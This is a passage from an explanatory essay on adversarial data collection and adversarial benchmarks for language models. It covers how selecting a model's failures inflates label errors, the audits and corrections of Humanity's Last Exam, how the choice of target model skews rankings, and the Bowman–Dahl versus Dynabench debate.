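Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on two outside NLI sets: HANS, which catches models that rely on word overlap, and a part of MultiNLI with genres missing from its training data. All three models scored about the same on these sets as the model they had started from. Twenty rounds of adversarial writing had improved the handling of ten paragraphs without improving NLI in general. Kaushik and colleagues tested mainly on other people's questions about other texts, and they also found no benefit there.

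The two studies still differ on whether adversarial data does harm, and the amount of data per passage is probably part of the reason. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 examples for every paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues trained on about three questions per passage. A person writing standard hypotheses about Faraday will soon use up the obvious facts, such as his mother's name. Someone who has to beat a model that already handles those facts correctly might work out that "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", as one worker did. With only three questions per passage, many obvious questions are still useful for training.

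The number of rounds is therefore only part of the explanation. By round 20, data written against the fixed model was also better than data written without a model, although writers were still working against the same model as in round 1. More examples about the same paragraphs were enough to reverse the early result, and retraining the model increased the advantage.

The choice of training examples also matters. Wallace and colleagues kept attempts that failed to fool the model and checked every label, so their data is more like the random adversarial questions than the ones selected for fooling a model. The comparable loss in the question-answering study was about one point.

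The two-by-two experiment by Bartolo and colleagues supports this explanation. A single round of writing against a target model improved results on outside datasets, so extra rounds can't explain the gain. Kaushik and colleagues found the opposite. But in the Bartolo experiment the target got only about 2% of the questions wrong, so the training data was almost entirely failed attempts to fool it. Trying to fool a model may push people towards better questions, while selecting only the successes adds errors and distorts the mixture of questions. The two experiments also differed in size and targets, so this reading is plausible but not established.

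The tasks also differ. A question writer can avoid dates, whereas an NLI writer still has to produce a fair number of examples with each label. Nobody has run the question-answering study for 20 rounds or the NLI study on thousands of passages. Developers would want long-running adversarial collection over varied texts to improve performance on texts not used for collection, but it is unknown whether it would.

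Results on different outside tests can also conflict. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained OPT and OLMo2 models on SNLI or MultiNLI and tracked their scores on seven other NLI sets. After removing the part of each score that performance on the training dataset could predict, they checked whether a model that was doing unusually well on one outside set was also doing so on another. Scores on the same two sets could be positively related for some models and negatively related for others.

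Boglioni and colleagues found that the largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. They used at most 128 training examples, far fewer than either 2021 study, but their result still gives reason to distrust conclusions drawn from one or two outside datasets. The 12 datasets in the question-answering study are a much better basis for conclusions than the two in the NLI study.

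Resistance to attack is a separate kind of reliability. As Wallace and colleagues retrained their model, workers fooled it less and less often, while their success against a model that was not retrained stayed roughly constant. A developer whose users will look for weaknesses may accept slightly worse performance on ordinary text to gain this resistance.

### What has changed with large language models

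No one seems to have published a repeat of either experiment with a large language model, although companies still pay people to write examples that defeat one. Outlier, for example, asks contributors on its recruitment page, *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, for prompts that will "stump the AI model". The work has become harder. An expert quoted in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* could find three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 failed, but only one or two that GPT-5 failed. This is one person's experience from 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger.

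The closest evidence comes from training on examples that people wrote for ordinary datasets and that a model later got wrong. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 10,000 SNLI examples. They then replaced some of these with other SNLI examples that the fine-tuned model had misclassified, and trained again. Average accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.4% on a group of difficult test sets from outside SNLI, including ANLI, and fell from 79.6% to 78.6% on a group of easier ones.

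Label errors are again a likely reason. Stacey and colleagues disagreed with 54% of the labels in a sample of 50 misclassified examples, compared with 4% for ordinary SNLI training data. Choosing examples on which the model was uncertain worked better. The label error rate was 24%, and accuracy on the difficult sets rose to 61.1%, a gain that became statistically significant when they repeated the training 20 times. Accuracy on the easier sets changed little.

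But GPT-4o mini scored 64.8% on the difficult sets before any fine-tuning, more than it scored after training on any of these selections. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 76.9% to 65.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on SNLI. The models of 2021 could hardly do these tasks without task-specific training, so the useful comparison was between two kinds of training data. A study of a current model would also need to test the model without fine-tuning.

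Hard examples have helped more in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a problem several times and learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) measured how often each model solved each training problem, then trained it on a tenth of the problems. On school mathematics, training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 39.4 points, compared with 34.9 for a random tenth and 8.3 for the easiest tenth.

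The easy problems failed because the model learns from differences between its attempts at a problem, and there are none when every attempt is right. There are also none when every attempt is wrong, so a problem the model always gets wrong is useless until the model begins to solve it occasionally. Pikus and colleagues found that hard problems kept producing a mix of right and wrong attempts for longer than easy ones.

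The reported score on a harder outside test also rose, from 33.3% to 40.0%, but the test had only 15 questions, so the model solved just one more than before.

*Frontier Learning* (2026) supports the general idea with puzzles near the limit of what a model can solve. On one type of puzzle, its training method reached 47.2% accuracy at the hard levels, while no other method got above 18.2%. Every method did well on the easy levels.

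None of these problems came from people trying to fool a model, and a program can check the answers to mathematics problems and puzzles. Trick questions that people write about a passage can't be checked this way, so wrong labels can accumulate quickly, as the misclassified SNLI examples show.

The sizes of the gains and losses from 2021 probably don't carry over to current models, because the 2021 models started with far less knowledge and the new examples made up much or all of their question-answering training. The finding most likely to hold is that a collection of a model's apparent failures contains unusually many human mistakes, since Stacey and colleagues saw the same thing in a much stronger model. The share of human mistakes should grow as models improve, as it did between the first and second rounds of ANLI.

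## What a score on an adversarial test set means

Most adversarial test sets keep the examples on which a model's answer differed from the writer's. As models improve, writers' mistakes cause a larger share of these differences, so even careful writers can end up with a test set full of their own mistakes.

### How a few wrong labels become many

Suppose people write 1,000 questions with two possible answers each and label 50 of them (5%) wrongly. Suppose also that the target model gives the true answer 90% of the time, whether or not the label is right.

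- Of the 950 correctly labelled questions, the model gets 10% wrong, which makes 95 real failures.
- Of the 50 mislabelled questions, the model gives the true answer to 90%. Those 45 answers contradict the labels, so they look like failures.
- On the other 5 mislabelled questions, the model makes the same mistake as the writer and appears to be right.

The writers therefore collect 140 apparent failures, and 45 of them (32%) are mislabelled.

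Now suppose the model's accuracy rises to 98% and the writers are as careful as before. There are only 19 real failures, but 49 false ones, so 72% of the collection is mislabelled. If *e* is the share of wrong labels and *a* is the model's accuracy, the general formula is:

mislabelled share = e × a / [ e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a) ]

The share passes one half as soon as the model makes fewer mistakes than the writers.

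The assumption that the model does equally well on mislabelled questions is probably too generous, because a confusing question can mislead both people and models. If the model gave the true answer to only 60% of the mislabelled questions, the two shares would fall to 24% and 61%.

Label validation helps a great deal. Suppose, again for illustration, that a checker confirms 95% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones. The table gives the share of confirmed examples that are still mislabelled.

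| | Model 90% accurate | Model 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | 32% | 72% |
| One checker | 9% | 35% |
| Two checkers, who must both agree | 2% | 10% |

The second checker helps this much only if the two checkers make their mistakes independently. A question with a tempting wrong answer may mislead the writer and both checkers. On specialist subjects, a checker may also accept far more than 20% of the wrong labels because they lack time or knowledge.

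Wrong labels also lower the score a model can earn by answering correctly. On the unvalidated set collected against the 90% model, a perfect model would score 68%. A model could score higher only by reproducing some of the writers' mistakes.

The same reasoning can help people find wrong labels. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks that flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and the answer key gave a different one. An automated verifier examined about 1,000 of the flagged questions and judged the key wrong in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%, with most of the rest uncertain. Models can evidently make the same mistake, so their agreement justifies checking a label but isn't enough to justify changing it.

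### Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong labels are a bigger danger with research-level questions than with film reviews, because nobody can check a research-level question in a few seconds. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Experts wrote the questions, and a question could go forward only if leading models of the time had failed on it.

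Writers made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models and went to expert reviewers. The reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

A rough calculation shows why this was risky. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong answer key, the models would be marked wrong on most of them, because a model would rarely give the same wrong answer as the writer. These could then make up as much as 27% of the 13,000 questions. The true figure could be quite different, because the 5% is a guess and writers often made several attempts at one question.

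FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

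Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that their own experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. The rate on that subset rose to 25% when only one expert reviewed each question, which is close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong. The organisers had already offered a bounty for reports of faulty questions, and they announced HLE-Rolling, a version that would include corrections and new questions.

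### What happened when the answers were corrected

A team at Alibaba later reviewed the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many corrections affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring, so the 27% accepted unchanged were not the only sound questions.

One correction concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question was what fraction of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. A model that gave the theoretical value would have been marked wrong before the correction.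 An engineer might still defend the old answer, so the corrections also involve judgement.

The next table gives the accuracy of five models on the text-only questions. The "repaired" columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Repaired, original | Repaired, corrected | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
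| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The gains reveal how many questions needed repair. Only the repaired questions can change a model's score, so:

repaired share = gain on all questions / gain on repaired questions

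For Gemini 3 Pro this is 7.8 / 29.9, or 26%, and the figure is the same for the other four models in the table. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer that could affect scores, not counting any faults among the uncertain questions.

Once repaired, these questions were easier than the rest, especially for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right but 24% of the others. Selecting questions that models get wrong would produce this difference, because a wrong key can make even an easy question look hard by marking correct answers as wrong. The repairs may also explain some of the difference. Zhai and colleagues used leading models to check answers and suggest corrections, which could have favoured the answers that models tend to give.

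The models' confidence also points to faulty answer keys. Repairing the questions cut a measure of the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy on them from 63 to 28. Some of the model's apparent overconfidence had come from correct answers that the faulty keys marked wrong.

### Scores since the launch

When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored about 3% and OpenAI's o1 less than 10%. The scores were low partly because of the filter, and Phan and colleagues warned against reading small changes near zero as progress. The table shows that by February 2026 the best of these models had reached 40% on the original questions. Those models are now several generations old.

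Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, dropped the original exam from its main index in October 2026 and now uses HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Its methods guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists the original as a "legacy" test. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

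A score on HLE-Diamond can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores, because the refined set leaves out more than half of the original questions. Some of any increase could come from removing faulty questions, since scores also rose when Zhai and colleagues corrected such questions.

### Eighteen target models

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had to choose which models to use as a filter. Different models would have let different questions through. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the effect of this choice using 18 target models and three ways of making a test harder:

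- AFLite, a program that filters out easy examples from an existing dataset
- TextFooler, a program that alters examples to change a model's answer
- writing by people with a model in the loop, for which they used ANLI and AdversarialQA

All three methods could produce harder tests, and the tests were harder when the target model was stronger. But the choice of target could considerably change how the models ranked.

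Phang and colleagues tested AFLite most thoroughly, on SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The procedure works as follows.

1. Train the target model on a small part of the training data, so that it can turn each example into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Train many simple classifiers on these lists, each using a different random portion of the data.
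3. Have the classifiers predict the labels of examples they haven't trained on.
4. Remove the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeat until few are left to remove.

Phang and colleagues trained the classifiers only on training data but used them to filter the test data as well. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the test examples. They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

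On the full MultiNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest target, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Filtered scores on both NLI datasets were between about 35% and 45%.

That makes a ranking fragile. Eighteen models spread over ten points are on average only 0.6 points apart. If a filtered test had 1,000 examples, the standard error of a 40% score would be:

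√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) = 1.5 points

Chance alone could therefore reorder many of the models. On the two multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed well above random guessing, the stronger models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order varied with the target.

AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of examples that people disagree about. Five crowd workers had labelled each test example in SNLI and MultiNLI. Their agreement was consistently high on the examples removed in the first pass, but on those that survived the filter, it was lower when the target model was stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the surviving examples were difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled. Whatever the mix, the comparison between models depends on the labels that people agree on least.

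One proposal for scoring examples on which people disagree is to have the model predict how their votes will divide. If three of five people chose "neutral" and two chose "entailment", a model could earn credit for predicting that split. Ordinary accuracy treats the two minority votes as mistakes.

### Why a model that resembles the target loses

Phang and colleagues also compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered using the same pretrained model. Nearly all the models fell several places, and none rose.

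In an invented example, model A is the target, and the organisers keep the 100 questions out of 1,000 that it gets wrong. Model B resembles A and shares half of its mistakes. Model C is weaker, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's.

| Model | Mistakes on all 1,000 | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Mistakes on the 100 kept | Score on the 100 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 100 | 90% | 100 | 0% |
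| B (similar to A) | 100 | 90% | 50 | 50% |
| C (different from A) | 200 | 80% | 20 | 80% |

B makes half as many mistakes as C but scores 30 points lower on the adversarial set, because the organisers discarded the questions that A got right. Those questions included 50 of B's mistakes and 180 of C's.

Two versions of one pretrained model have learned from the same text, so they probably share many blind spots, which puts them in B's position. Models from one company, or models trained on each other's output, could be in the same position.

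There is less evidence about test sets that people write to fool a particular model. On rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, most of the 18 models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers were trying to fool, scored well below guessing. Only two of the 18 models had served as targets for ANLI or AdversarialQA, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

Using several different models as targets should reduce the penalty for resembling any one of them. But it costs more, and according to Phang and colleagues it would not solve the problem of contested labels. If every model in a varied group disagrees with the answer key on a question, the key may be especially likely to be wrong.

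### The case against adversarial benchmarks

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warned about results like model C's lead over model B. They accepted that ordinary benchmarks were failing, since models with very high scores still made elementary mistakes. But they argued that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark.

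Critics of adversarial test sets argue mainly that the sets cover too little. A benchmark for reading comprehension should test everything that reading comprehension requires. If the target model already handles negation, adversarial selection will remove most questions about negation, and a new model that can't handle negation will lose few points. The score then measures how well a model does on the target's weak spots rather than how well it reads overall.

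Selection also gives developers a bad incentive. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the target or just by making different ones. Bowman and Dahl called the second case being "different without being better". A developer might even avoid the target's training data so that the new model would not share the target's errors.

At the extreme, anyone can build a test entirely from questions a model got wrong, and the model will score zero on it. This is possible for any imperfect model, so the zero doesn't measure how good the model is.

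Bowman and Dahl wanted benchmarks that cover the whole task, have reliable labels, are large enough to detect small differences, and discourage social bias. They recognised that some examples have no single right label. For example, most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have argued that it does. A benchmark should leave such examples out or allow more than one answer.

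They objected to making a frozen collection of one model's failures the main measure of progress, but they did not reject every use of adversarial writing. They thought a healthy evaluation system could include periodic competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several models. They also mentioned the 2017 contest and contrast sets as promising ways for experts to fill gaps in an ordinary test.

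Size is the weak point in their alternative. To detect a difference of *d* between two models with an accuracy near *p*, a test needs a number of examples roughly proportional to:

p × (1 − p) / d²

Raising a model's accuracy from 80% to 81% or from 98% to 98.1% removes 5% of its errors, but by this formula the second improvement takes about 12 times as many examples to detect. Bowman and Dahl put the increase at a hundredfold. They estimated that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. Most of that money would go to questions that both models answer correctly, which don't help show which is better.

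### The case for benchmarks that move

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defended adversarial collection in *Dynabench*, the paper that introduced the website of that name. They observed that models had reached the top of GLUE, a well-known collection of language tests, within a year of its release. A fixed test gives developers a reason to improve on that test alone, and once scores are near the maximum, the test can't show whether the next model is better.

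One proposal was to keep repeating ANLI's cycle of attack and retraining, always with the best current models as targets. A model's error rate while people try to fool it would then measure progress until people can no longer find mistakes.

They also disputed what a benchmark should measure. They thought average accuracy on typical text was much less interesting than worst-case performance, because people may rely on a system where a rare mistake has serious consequences. On this view, an adversarial test set is meant to leave out what the model already handles.

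Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of the objections. They recommended using several models with different designs as targets, so that a test wouldn't depend on one model's quirks. They had begun to do this in a fourth round of NLI collection. They also recommended testing models on every earlier round and on good ordinary test sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight, to keep models from forgetting old skills. They compared this with software testing, where programmers keep their old tests when they write new ones.

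Kiela and colleagues didn't think changing benchmarks would make comparison impossible. The translation conference WMT used new test sets every year, and researchers accepted that scores from different years weren't comparable. ANLI examples cost about $1 each, compared with 50 cents for SNLI and 64 cents for MultiNLI, but Kiela and colleagues argued that the ANLI examples might stay useful for longer.

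Testing on all rounds answers much, but not all, of Bowman and Dahl's argument about coverage. If every target model since the first round could handle negation, negation may be rare in every round, and a new model's failure on it will go unnoticed. Only the ordinary test sets would reveal that failure, so the defence of Dynabench depends on keeping them, the kind of test that Bowman and Dahl wanted to improve.

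The two sides also differ on how to use a limited budget. A developer may learn more about whether a model is safe to rely on from 500 attempts to break it than from 50,000 typical questions. But a researcher comparing how well two models read needs the typical questions, as models B and C illustrate.

### Dynabench and its successors

Dynabench opened with hate-speech detection and the three tasks described earlier. Kiela and colleagues reported validated error rates from 33% for NLI to 44% for hate speech, which they took as evidence that language processing was far from solved.

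The NLI figure is hard to reconcile with the fooling rates in ANLI, which supplied about 169,000 of the task's 170,294 examples. ANLI's three rounds had rates between 8% and 18%, which would give an overall rate of about 10%. Kiela and colleagues defined the rate as validated errors divided by all examples, so they may have counted only some of the examples or averaged the rounds differently.

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended Dynabench with a service that runs submitted models in the cloud. The service measures memory use, speed and robustness as well as accuracy, and lets people try out the models. *Dynatask* (2022) presented software that makes it easier for other researchers to set up their own tasks. There seems to be no recent public account of how much Dynabench is used, and the leading model comparisons of 2026 come from elsewhere.

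Like Dynabench, those comparisons do replace their tests often. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, it removed questions that models had already mastered from its test of factual knowledge. Bowman and Dahl worried about this kind of removal because nobody will notice if a later model gets those questions wrong. The firm also introduced a separate index that tracks models over time on one continuous scale, to try to keep results comparable as the tests change.

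*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Google DeepMind has invited the public to look for easy tasks that leading models still fail, in a three-week competition with $50,000 in prizes (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

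Easy questions reduce the risk of wrong labels but don't remove it. The best five models get 96% to 98% of the existing prompts right on a single try. If one submitted question in 200 had a wrong label and a model was 97% accurate, then by the formula for label errors, 14% of the model's apparent failures would be on mislabelled questions.

The prompts come in groups of four related versions. When a model had to get all four right, the average score of the best five models fell to 85.8%. Most of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers, because four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only 88.5% of the time. The stricter measure is still useful to someone who needs a system to be right every time.

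### Break rates, error rates and rankings

The 2017 contest counted every pair that a breaker submitted, including those the systems got right, so its break rate has a clear denominator and wrong labels can distort it only to a limited extent. If 5% of the pairs contained one wrong label, a perfect system would show a break rate of 5%. If writers mislabeled items at the same rate but the test set kept only apparent failures, a perfect system could lose 32 points, as in the first example above.

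If a test set has enough sentence pairs that test the same change in meaning, a high break rate on them is evidence that the system doesn't handle that change. The rate doesn't measure how often users will see the failure, because breakers choose sentences they expect the system to get wrong.

A model's error rate can be measured on the finished test set or while the examples are being collected. If the finished set contains only the target model's failures, that model's error rate is 100% by construction and therefore uninformative. The fooling rate during collection is more informative, but it also depends on the writers' skill and pay, the number of tries they get and the texts they receive. Kiela and colleagues expected linguists to fool the models much more often than crowd workers did.

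If organisers randomly assign similar writers to two models under the same rules, a lower fooling rate for one model is good evidence that it is harder to fool. Bowman and Dahl's proposed competitions would make this comparison, so both sides of the dispute could accept it. FEVER 2.0's potency is a related measure that also penalises wrong labels. AdvScore adds a comparison with people, which helps separate questions that are hard for models from those that are hard for everyone.

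Of the conclusions drawn from adversarial test scores, a ranking of models requires the most evidence. Phang and colleagues advised researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of its target, the model it was built to fool. Repeating the ranking on sets built against other targets would also help. If the order changes, the ranking reflects the choice of target at least as much as the models' ability.

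Correcting labels can be another check. For the five models in the table above, correcting Humanity's Last Exam raised every score by 8 to 10 points but left the order unchanged, so the ranking was more trustworthy than the scores. On the repaired questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Rankings on other benchmarks have been less stable. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests for writing database queries, where correcting the questions and reference answers changed the order of the methods.
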